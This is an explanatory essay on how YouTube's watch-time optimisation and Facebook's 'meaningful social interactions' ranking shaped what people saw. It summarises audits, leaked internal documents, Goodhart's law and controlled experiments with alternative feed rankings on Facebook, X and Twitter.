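In his 2013 slides, Harris described someone clicking on a related video and staying up until three. A year earlier, YouTube had begun choosing related videos by how much viewing they would lead to. It had previously favoured videos that attracted clicks, and uploaders had learned that a misleading thumbnail could attract them. *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube's explanation of the change, mentioned "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, the engineer Cristos Goodrow described a tennis fan who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps landing on videos of people talking about it in their bedrooms. A system that counts clicks would count each of those videos as a success even though the fan was disappointed.

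Goodrow had proposed the new measure to YouTube's leaders in September 2011. His e-mail began, "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time." Corby-Tuech quotes it in *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, from a book by the investor John Doerr. YouTube applied the measure to suggested videos in March 2012 and, as it announced that October, to search results. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but people spent more time watching.

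The company was interested in the whole visit, including what people watched after the suggested video, so it advised uploaders against making videos longer or shorter to suit the system. It justified the change by saying that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and that more watching brings in more revenue. The first reason is the revealed-preference argument again. It works well for misleading thumbnails, because someone who closes a video after ten seconds probably didn't want it. It is less convincing for the fourth hour of an evening, when people may just be finding it hard to stop, as in Kleinberg and his co-authors' model.

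### A billion hours a day

In 2012 YouTube also set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day. People were then watching about 4 billion hours a month, or some 130 million a day, so the company was aiming for more than seven times as much. By 2014 it was a third of the way there, according to MediaPost. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive that year, later said she had thought "such a clear and measurable objective would energize people".

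YouTube reached the target in October 2016. Shortform's summary of Doerr's book reports that the team made about 150 changes that year, each of which raised watch time by only 0.2 per cent. If those gains compounded, they came to about 35 per cent (1.002^150 ≈ 1.35). According to Doerr's account, the team also gave up some watch time for better videos, though only after working out how much each decision would lose. Tubefilter's *YouTube now gets 1 billion hours of watch time on TVs* (2024) reported that by February 2024 people were watching a billion hours a day on television screens alone.

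### Ranking by expected watch time

In 2016, Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin published the method behind the recommendations in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. Their method has two stages. The first, candidate generation, cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred. A neural network learns to predict which video a person will watch next from their watch and search history. It represents each user and each video as a list of numbers, and the system picks the videos whose numbers best match the user's.

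A second network then ranks those few hundred. It can use more detail, such as how many videos from the same channel the user has watched, or whether YouTube has already shown the user this video without getting a click. The engineers trained it by logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Ordinary logistic regression would have given the odds of a click. The engineers instead weighted each click by the time the person then spent watching, and gave each ignored recommendation a weight of one. If YouTube shows a video *N* times and *k* people click, watching for *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on up to *T*ₖ, the odds that the network learns are:

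odds = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₖ) / (*N* − *k*)

People ignore most recommendations, so *N* − *k* is nearly the same as *N*, and the odds are close to the video's average watch time per showing. In the invented example below, YouTube has shown three videos 100 times each.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Learned odds | Average minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan talking, with a misleading thumbnail | 10 | 1 | 10/90 = 0.11 | 0.10 |
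| Match highlights | 4 | 10 | 40/96 = 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Long film claiming that the moon landings were faked | 2 | 40 | 80/98 = 0.82 | 0.80 |

The 2016 method puts the misleading video last, as YouTube wanted, whereas a ranking by clicks would put it first. But the method also puts the moon film first, even though 98 out of 100 people ignored it. A careful documentary about the moon landings that two people watched for forty minutes would get the same score. The real network estimates the odds from what it knows about both the user and the video, rather than keeping a tally for each video, so the film would rank first mainly for people who resemble the two who watched it.

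### What Chaslot proposed, and his audits

Guillaume Chaslot, a French programmer with a doctorate on the game of Go, worked on YouTube's recommendations around the time of the switch. He told KQED that he found the site full of videos claiming that the earth is flat or that vaccines cause illness, and that the algorithms he worked on were promoting them. By his account, he told his manager that he wanted to build algorithms to get people out of such bubbles, continued after the manager advised against it, and was fired by Google. He left in 2013, and neither Google nor YouTube addressed the reason when MIT Technology Review asked in 2018.

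With one of his prototypes, someone who searched for "Ford Focus" would see results about that car, then, further down the page, cars in general, and finally other interests from past searches, such as ice skating. The tool would widen what people see without addressing whether it is true. Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2019 that he had also proposed tools against hoax videos and that management was not interested. These accounts all come from Chaslot. They gain some support from Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in the same article, that several senior employees had left YouTube within a year over its inaction on misinformation, and that former staff said Wojcicki and her team had brushed their concerns aside.

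In an interview with O'Reilly, Chaslot explained how a goal that ignores a video's content could favour some messages over others. A video that convinces people the media are lying will keep them on YouTube, because they stop going to other sources. When the system did something strange, he said, his colleagues blamed the users, reasoning that if it showed violent videos, users must be violent. He thought the results would be different if the goal were based, for example, on asking people whether a video had helped them in their lives.

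In 2016 Chaslot began testing the recommendations from outside YouTube. His software opened a video, followed the "Up next" recommendation, and repeated the process. On a site called AlgoTransparency, he published the videos that came up most often. Of the videos recommended after a search on climate change, 70 per cent called it a hoax, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017), a blog post from Utrecht University. In 2019 he found that, among videos analysing the Mueller report on Russian interference, the one recommended from the most channels came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster.

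Google told The Next Web that it could not reproduce this result or most of Chaslot's other results, and that his method did not reflect how recommendations work (*'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm*, 2019). Chaslot replied that the company could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends.

Chaslot's figures are not good evidence of what people watch, because he chose the search terms himself and his software followed links without a viewer's preferences. He also could not find out how many people had received a given recommendation. Goodrow says that uploaders post far more videos claiming the earth is flat than videos claiming it is round, since few people feel the need to argue that it is round. A search on the question will therefore turn up mostly flat-earth videos under almost any ranking. But Chaslot did show that YouTube's software would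 recommend these videos to someone who had only asked a question, and the company later decided to stop much of this.

### Satisfaction surveys and the 2019 changes

YouTube's main reply to Chaslot was that he was describing an old system, and it said in 2018 that it had moved beyond watch time and now also considered viewers' satisfaction. Goodrow explains that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so a model predicts their answers, and engineers check it against real answers kept out of its training. Chaslot had told O'Reilly that YouTube did not even try such alternatives, but he seems to have been wrong or out of date on that point.

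The surveys' effect is harder to judge. Fortune reported in April 2019 that the company was still working out a measure called "quality watch time". YouTube does not publish how much weight it gives predicted satisfaction relative to predicted minutes watched. Todd Beaupré, who works on its recommendations, still named satisfaction alongside watch time and clicks in 2025, according to Search Engine Journal.

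Surveys also cannot solve the problem Chaslot raised, because someone may be delighted with a video claiming the earth is flat, as Goodrow himself points out. YouTube therefore added a separate judgment about content. In January 2019 it announced in *Continuing our work to improve recommendations* that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and of harmful misinformation such as phony miracle cures. Up to nine outside evaluators assess each sampled video, and a model trained on their opinions assesses the rest. The videos stay on the site, and people can still find them through search or a subscription.

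By that autumn, after more than 30 changes, Americans were spending 70 per cent less time watching such videos on the recommendation of channels they did not subscribe to, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. YouTube produced this figure itself, for a category it defined, by comparing two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups. Taken at face value, the figure supports part of Chaslot's case. If the changes removed 70 per cent of that viewing, recommendations had been producing more than three times as much of it a few months earlier. YouTube says that such videos make up a fraction of one per cent of American viewing. On a service where people watch a billion hours a day, even a tenth of one per cent would be a million hours.

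The company denies that it ever gained from these videos. Goodrow writes that many advertisers avoid them, and that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. Facebook's clickbait test had a similar result. But YouTube's result is about tabloid-style videos, and a small group of devoted viewers could still find conspiracy videos more gripping than anything else on the site.

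### Testing the rabbit hole

Chaslot's audits grew into a larger claim that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers step by step to extreme videos. The Markup traces this claim from his work to a 2018 column by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer", and to a front-page *New York Times* story in 2019 about a young man named Caleb Cain. Researchers also use "rabbit hole" for something milder. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat, 2023) uses the term for a feed that narrows to a few specialised subjects, which can be harmless ones such as chess.

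If recommendations were radicalising people on a large scale, viewing should become more extreme as people watch more. Homa Hosseinmardi and her co-authors tested this in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), using the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. On average, viewing of radical videos did not increase over time or within a session, and it was correlated with visits to similar sites elsewhere. The records are especially useful because they cover the years before YouTube's 2019 changes, but they show only what people watched, not what YouTube recommended to them or what they would have watched without its recommendations.

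To separate the two, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, had automated accounts copy real people. They used the 2021 and 2022 viewing histories of 125 Americans, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right news. For each person, four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube would treat them as identical users. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations: one always took the top suggestion beside the video, another a random one from the same list, and the last a random one from the homepage.

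The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for people with centrist tastes and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

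This is the best evidence that today's recommendations do not generally push people to extremes, but the comparison is weakened because the real person's choices include clicks on recommendations. Someone who always picks the angriest of thirty recommended videos will appear to have a strong preference, even though YouTube put that video on the list. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and had no data from phones. They apply their findings only to the period after 2019 because nobody outside YouTube can rebuild the earlier system.

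In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues combined surveys with browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020 to study who watches such videos. A small group who had already scored high on racial and gender resentment accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who didn't subscribe. Subscribing leads YouTube to recommend more from the same channel, so the system may well help keep viewers there even if it seldom brings them in.

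In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether recommendations change opinions, using four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos, and gave people either balanced or slanted suggestions on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. Even heavily slanted suggestions had little effect on people's views. However, the exposure was brief, and a changed opinion on the minimum wage is very different from what happened to Cain over several years.

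Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, followed people for longer. They compared a year of viewing by 52 Americans who had become more willing to support lawbreaking or violence for a cause with that of 286 whose views had hardly changed. The first group watched videos with 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance. But their exposure to both fell during the year, which fits poorly with the idea that an increasingly angry feed was driving them. The groups are also small, and angry people may seek out angry videos.

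Together, these studies largely refute the claim that YouTube now turns large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists. They do not rule out that it did so to some people before 2019, or that it still retains viewers who already subscribe to an extremist channel. Chaslot's original complaint was that a system built to maximise watch time will recommend falsehoods if they hold people's attention, which could be true even if no viewers became extremists.

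### Extreme videos and lost evenings

Harris's complaint about staying up until three applies equally to people watching tennis highlights. Watching too much and becoming more extreme need not affect the same people. In Chandio and Nithyanand's data, those who became more extreme had watched fewer videos on average (1,447 in the year) than those who had not (1,894).

The rabbit-hole studies can't show whether YouTube keeps people watching for longer than they would like, because Hosseinmardi's accounts all watched a fixed number of videos and Liu and colleagues were studying opinions. YouTube's own results are more informative, because watch time rose as soon as the company began to optimise for it in 2012. Some of that increase must have come from showing people fewer misleading videos, and some may have come from making it harder to stop watching. YouTube has not published anything that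 would show how much came from each.

Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching "random videos" when he could have been learning a language, and says YouTube does not want people to regret their viewing. Valued watchtime accounts for some of that regret, because viewers will give a dull video two stars. But the survey has them rate only the video, so someone can honestly give five stars to an excellent one at two in the morning and still wish they had gone to bed. Harris made this point in his answer to Chris Anderson at TED.

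Chaslot told The Next Web that he still clicked on "stupid" things when YouTube recommended them, so he had installed a browser extension that removes the recommendations. YouTube could test how recommendations affect users by hiding them from a random group for a few months, then asking that group and a control group whether they were happy with how long they had watched.

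## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the warnings of its own staff

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg borrowed Harris's phrase "time well spent" and announced that Facebook's News Feed, the ranked list of posts people see when they open the site, would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Facebook would promote posts that got friends and relatives talking and demote videos and articles that people watched or read passively. Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (2018) as more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg warned that time spent and some measures of engagement would fall.

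Facebook's shares fell 4.5 per cent the next day, Fortune (2018) reported. At the end of the month, Zuckerberg said the company had already reduced time spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, as quoted by Nieman Lab. VideoNuze's *Facebook Deemphasizes News Feed Video; Users’ Time Spent Drops* gives this as 5 per cent of the total, or about two minutes a day for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. But the reduction came from showing fewer viral videos in late 2017, as Inverse explained, so the new ranking cannot have caused it.

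In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents to American regulators, Congress and journalists. The documents reveal a second motive for the ranking change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Some staff feared that users would eventually leave. An employee gave both motives in a training video, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn people into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

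### Points for a like, points for a comment

To rank posts by meaningful interaction, Facebook had to score it numerically. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz gives the scale for the first half of 2018 from an internal note.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
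| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Teams used the points to measure success, and the feed favoured posts that software predicted would earn many points. Hagey and Horwitz describe the same scale but list some event replies at 30 points.

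A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols. "You people are all idiots" would qualify. Suppose a holiday photo gets 100 likes and four significant comments from friends, with no reduction for distance. It earns 100 + 4 × 30 = 220 points. A quarrel in a group gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 40 significant comments, which comes to 10 + 100 + 1,200 = 1,310 points, or 655 after halving. The quarrel wins easily, although the formula treats the people in it as less close. (The posts are invented.)

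The company built the scale in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and they cared more about who responded than about how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also gave some posts extra likes or comments and used the results to predict how much more people would post. Weights chosen to increase posting do not measure how much an interaction means to people, which partly explains why the scale departed from the survey and made even a bare reshare worth five likes. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI was based on substantial research, that the company had run three tests before launch, and that likes, comments and shares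 had counted in the ranking before.

Even the figure for closeness was less reliable than it looked. In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that ranking had changed what it means to add a friend. When software hides the posts of people a user doesn't care about, accepting a near-stranger's friend request has almost no downside, so a Facebook friendship is weaker evidence of a close relationship. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that colleagues disagreed with parts of the presentation.

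Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", made the feed more likely to show someone a post if a model predicted that it would collect comments and shares from other people as it passed along a chain of reshares. In a simplified, invented example, a reader has a 5 per cent chance of writing a significant comment on a baby photo and a 1 per cent chance of writing one on a political rumour. Each reshare leads to another 100 points further down the chain.

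| Post | Points expected from this reader's comment | Chance of a reshare | Points expected downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Political rumour | 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 | 2% | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The rumour ranks first, even though this reader is five times as likely to respond to the baby photo. Without the downstream part of the score, the photo would score much higher than the rumour.

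The change mostly worked for the company. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and generally raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that total time spent declined, as Facebook had predicted, but according to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, people spent more time looking at their feeds. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook. According to the same note, MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing in more video in 11 countries. The company brought passive video back where the new ranking had reduced the number of users, although Zuckerberg had presented such video as worse for people than conversation.

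### Publishers and parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts about animals and self-care got little response. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 per cent in the first half of the year.

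In a November 2018 memo, a Facebook researcher reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and found a similar pattern for 13 other popular publishers and sites. A shocking story will attract both, so the pattern does not prove that negative comments cause clicks, but publishers who wanted traffic still had reason to shock people. The researcher warned that some would do so at their audience's expense.

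Political parties told Facebook that they had already changed what they posted because of the new ranking. Two researchers wrote in April 2019 that a party's social media team in Poland estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative as a result. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own choices. But the Polish team's admission was unflattering, and parties in several countries described the same incentive.

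Evidence from outside the company is consistent with the staff's warnings but does not establish the cause. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, analysed posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. They compared the share of posts that were political after January 2018 with a statistical forecast of that share without the ranking change. In the first year, the share was 15.5 per cent above the forecast, equivalent to a rise from 18 per cent of posts to about 21. The number of political posts barely changed. Zaman and colleagues conclude that the ranking filtered out non-political posts, but they counted everything the pages and groups published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. A more likely explanation is that pages published fewer non-political posts, such as recipes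 and hobby photos, once these stopped reaching people.

Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, found two turning points in how Americans engaged with news on the platform between 2017 and 2020, one around the 2018 change and the other in early 2020, about when Facebook reduced the weight of shares. Around both, liberals and conservatives diverged further in the news they clicked on, and the quality of the sources declined. Reducing the weight of shares should have helped if that weight were the whole problem, but the pandemic began at the same time, and Fraxanet and colleagues say their data cannot separate the effect of the ranking from outside events.

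Facebook's main reply was about polarisation. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, argued that American polarisation began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where many people use it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Facebook is the chief cause, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded hostile posts and that publishers and parties responded to that incentive. The memo partly conceded this, saying the ranking change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

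Zuckerberg also told investors in October 2021 that critics were using leaked documents selectively to misrepresent the company. Haugen did choose which documents to copy, and a worried researcher's memo is not a company finding. The complaint is weaker against records of executives' decisions. Jurors in American trials saw more of the company's documents in 2026.

### Proposals to slow reshares

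Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality of content, concluded that the main problem was reshares, where misinformation and violent material were unusually common. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Other staff then focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing it for political and health posts cut the spread of false material, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

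The team wanted to go further, and its leader, Anna Stepanov, took the proposals to Zuckerberg. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing a wider change, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook would therefore reject a fix to the MSI metric if it materially lowered MSI. Facebook's year-long notification test suggests that a short test could easily make a fix look harmful even if it would help later.

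Facebook accepted more changes to its ranking in countries where staff feared violence. In Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, it made repeatedly reshared posts less prominent, and staff saw a drop in inflammatory material. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, describes a month-long comparison of three measures across most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. One slowed the spread of posts that were being reshared quickly, one demoted posts two or more reshares from their source, and one removed predictions of later resharing from the ranking of every post. Staff favoured such measures because they did not depend on software to recognise harmful posts, which it did poorly in many of those languages and countries. The company also did not have to judge each post.

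The proposals faced political objections as well as concerns about lost engagement. An employee wrote in *Political Influences on Content Policy* that the communications and policy teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. Facebook denied withholding News Feed changes because of their effect on any one party, but *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, disputes this. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits, which was close to what the integrity team had argued more than a year earlier.

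### The angry reaction

The same dispute played out over a single button. Since 2017 each reaction emoji had counted as much as five likes, on the theory that choosing one took more effort and showed stronger feeling. Before long an employee warned that this could favour controversial posts. Zuckerberg himself suggested that a user could click "angry" to show dislike, although the click would lead Facebook to show similar posts more often. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace what happened next:

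- In 2018 Facebook cut every reaction to four likes.
- In 2019 its data scientists found angry reactions to be much more frequent on political misinformation, false health claims and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for "angry", "wow" and "haha". Managers rejected a worldwide change at the last minute because they did not want to treat some emotions differently from others.
- In 2020 the company cut all reactions to one and a half likes. In September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

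Sceptics thought the story was unfair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Facebook had given all the reactions the same extra weight, so it had never singled out anger. The Cato Institute added that people clicked "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence overall. Both points are correct, but a feed ranks posts against each other, and angry clicks were concentrated on the posts that staff were trying to hold back. The extra weight could therefore make a large difference to how those posts ranked, even if angry clicks were rare across Facebook.

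The results of the final cut are better evidence than either side's calculations. After Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook had put off this change for more than a year. Even then, according to an internal document Metz quotes, the choice between zero and half a point depended partly on which would be easier to defend in public.

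### Problematic use and hidden likes

Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric used weights on reactions and reshares that affected what people saw, but it did not measure whether they used the site more than they wanted to. In a study published in 2019, Facebook researchers Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis surveyed 20,000 American users and matched their answers to records of their activity on the site. They counted use as problematic if people felt that Facebook was seriously harming their sleep, work or relationships and also found it hard to control their use. They estimated that at most 3.1 per cent of American users met this definition.

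*The Wall Street Journal* reported a much larger number from internal documents in November 2021. Company researchers had estimated that about one user in eight, or some 360 million people worldwide, used Facebook compulsively in ways that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The two surveys covered different populations and set different thresholds for a problem, so their figures are not directly comparable. Facebook replied that problematic use is not the same as addiction and pointed to the tools it had built. It had adopted some of its wellbeing team's suggestions, including optional reminders to take a break, but closed the team in late 2019.

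Neither survey shows that Facebook caused the lost sleep. Cheng and her colleagues found that people who reported problems were more likely to be going through something like a break-up, which can keep a person awake and online regardless of how the site is designed. These users were on the site more, especially at night, but spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed and a larger share looking at profiles, so a better feed might do little for some of them. They also rated Facebook as more valuable than other users did, so the company would not have detected the problem from their hours on the site or their ratings of it.

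In 2019 Instagram, which Facebook owns, began hiding like counts in several countries, so that people could see the totals on their own posts but not on anyone else's. Staff hoped this would relieve the pressure on teenagers. According to the documents, as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* described them in 2021, people interacted less with posts and advertisements, teenagers' social anxiety did not ease, and overall wellbeing did not change. Executives still told Zuckerberg that parents and the press would welcome a launch, and in May 2021 Instagram made hidden counts an option for everyone. The test shows that a plausible fix may not work. It is weaker evidence that like counts are harmless, because teenagers who worried about getting too few likes could still see how many they had.

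### Goodhart's law

Facebook treated its measure of "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) as a goal, as teenagers do with likes when they delete a photo that got too few. In 1975, when central banks were trying to steer the economy by controlling the money supply, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure."

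*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) states the problem mathematically. It takes a real goal *G* and a measure *M*, considers only the cases where *M* is above some level *m*, and then raises *m*. If the average of *G* among those cases keeps rising to its maximum, the measure is a safe target. In what the paper calls the strong case, the average instead falls to the lowest possible value. An invented set of 1,000 posts shows how this can happen when the measure is the number of comments.

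| Kind of post | Number | Comments on each | Worth to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly conversation | 380 | 5 | +1 |
| Quarrel | 20 | 50 | −1 |

A post picked at random is worth 0.36 on average. The average rises to 0.9 among posts with at least one comment, but falls to −1 among posts with more than five, all of which are quarrels. Facebook's researchers could have correctly found in a survey that people value comments, and still have built a feed full of arguments by seeking as many comments as possible.

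If publishers notice which posts rank highest and turn 80 of the friendly posts into quarrels, the average for posts with at least one comment falls from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the formula has not changed. *CHASE* (2026) studies what happens when many writers repeatedly adapt to a ranking, and treats the changing content as part of the ranking problem. The Polish party's posts were an adaptation of this kind. More crudely, people posted comments consisting of a single full stop to push items up the feed, because until late 2020 each one counted as much as 15 likes.

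Backstrom told reporters that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed an integrity team for that reason. But the team's tools had to counteract the ranking formula. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. In 2019, however, a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

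Whether MSI failed depends on its goal. It did fairly well at first at keeping people from drifting away from Facebook, but by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that it no longer increased the number of visits. It also had some value as a measure of meaningful contact, since people found posts from close connections more meaningful and staff found them more trustworthy. It failed where Facebook rewarded the sheer quantity of responses. There was early evidence of this in user surveys, whose results the ranking was not designed to raise. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Almost two years later, Zuckerberg was still asking how a fix would affect MSI.

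## Experiments that rank feeds by something other than engagement

Facebook's staff could test a ranking formula on some of the site's users, but outside researchers have to persuade a company to run such a test, pay people to change their own settings, or write a browser extension that reorders the feed before it appears. They have done all three since 2020, mostly to find out whether ranking affects people's politics. Some of the results are also relevant to Harris's complaint, because they show whether engagement ranking keeps people on a site longer and whether people say they want what it shows them.

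### Chronological order

The simplest alternative shows recent posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and makes no predictions. Accounts that post most often get the most space, so a news outlet with forty posts a day will crowd out a friend who posts once a week.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Their political knowledge and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

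Fortune (2023) reported that people given chronological feeds also spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. That supports Harris's argument about competition, but it is weaker evidence that engagement ranking keeps people scrolling against their will. A chronological feed may be easier to leave, or it may just be worse, and the two-selves model shows why time spent cannot tell us which explanation is right.

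In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other side, but their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

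These results seemed to show that feed algorithms have little effect on political views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, pointed out that the Meta experiment had only switched an algorithm off for people who had used it for years. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off without the company's help. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people, about a quarter of whom had been using the chronological feed.

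Some participants also installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news outlets | 27% | 11% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42% | 52% |
| Posts from political activists | 22% | 27% |
| Conservative posts | 15% | 17% |
| Liberal posts | 32% | 33% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

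Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 82 per cent of those switched to the algorithm said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The opinions of those who were switched also moved to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

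Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Those who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and the researchers found that their chronological feeds would now contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. A chronological feed therefore still reflects some of an algorithm's past recommendations. However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred the lasting effect from two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be unusual in ways that make them react more strongly to the algorithm.

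### Asking people what they want to see

Feeds can also be ranked by stated preferences, meaning what people say they want on reflection. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install an extension that collected the top ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see others like it.

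The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see more like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The bottom row partly supports both sides of the argument about revealed preference. Across all tweets, people liked Twitter's selection slightly better than the newest posts, so the algorithm was not simply showing them tweets they disliked. But they liked its political selections less, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that engagement ranking increased time on the site. The engagement-ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about the other political side.

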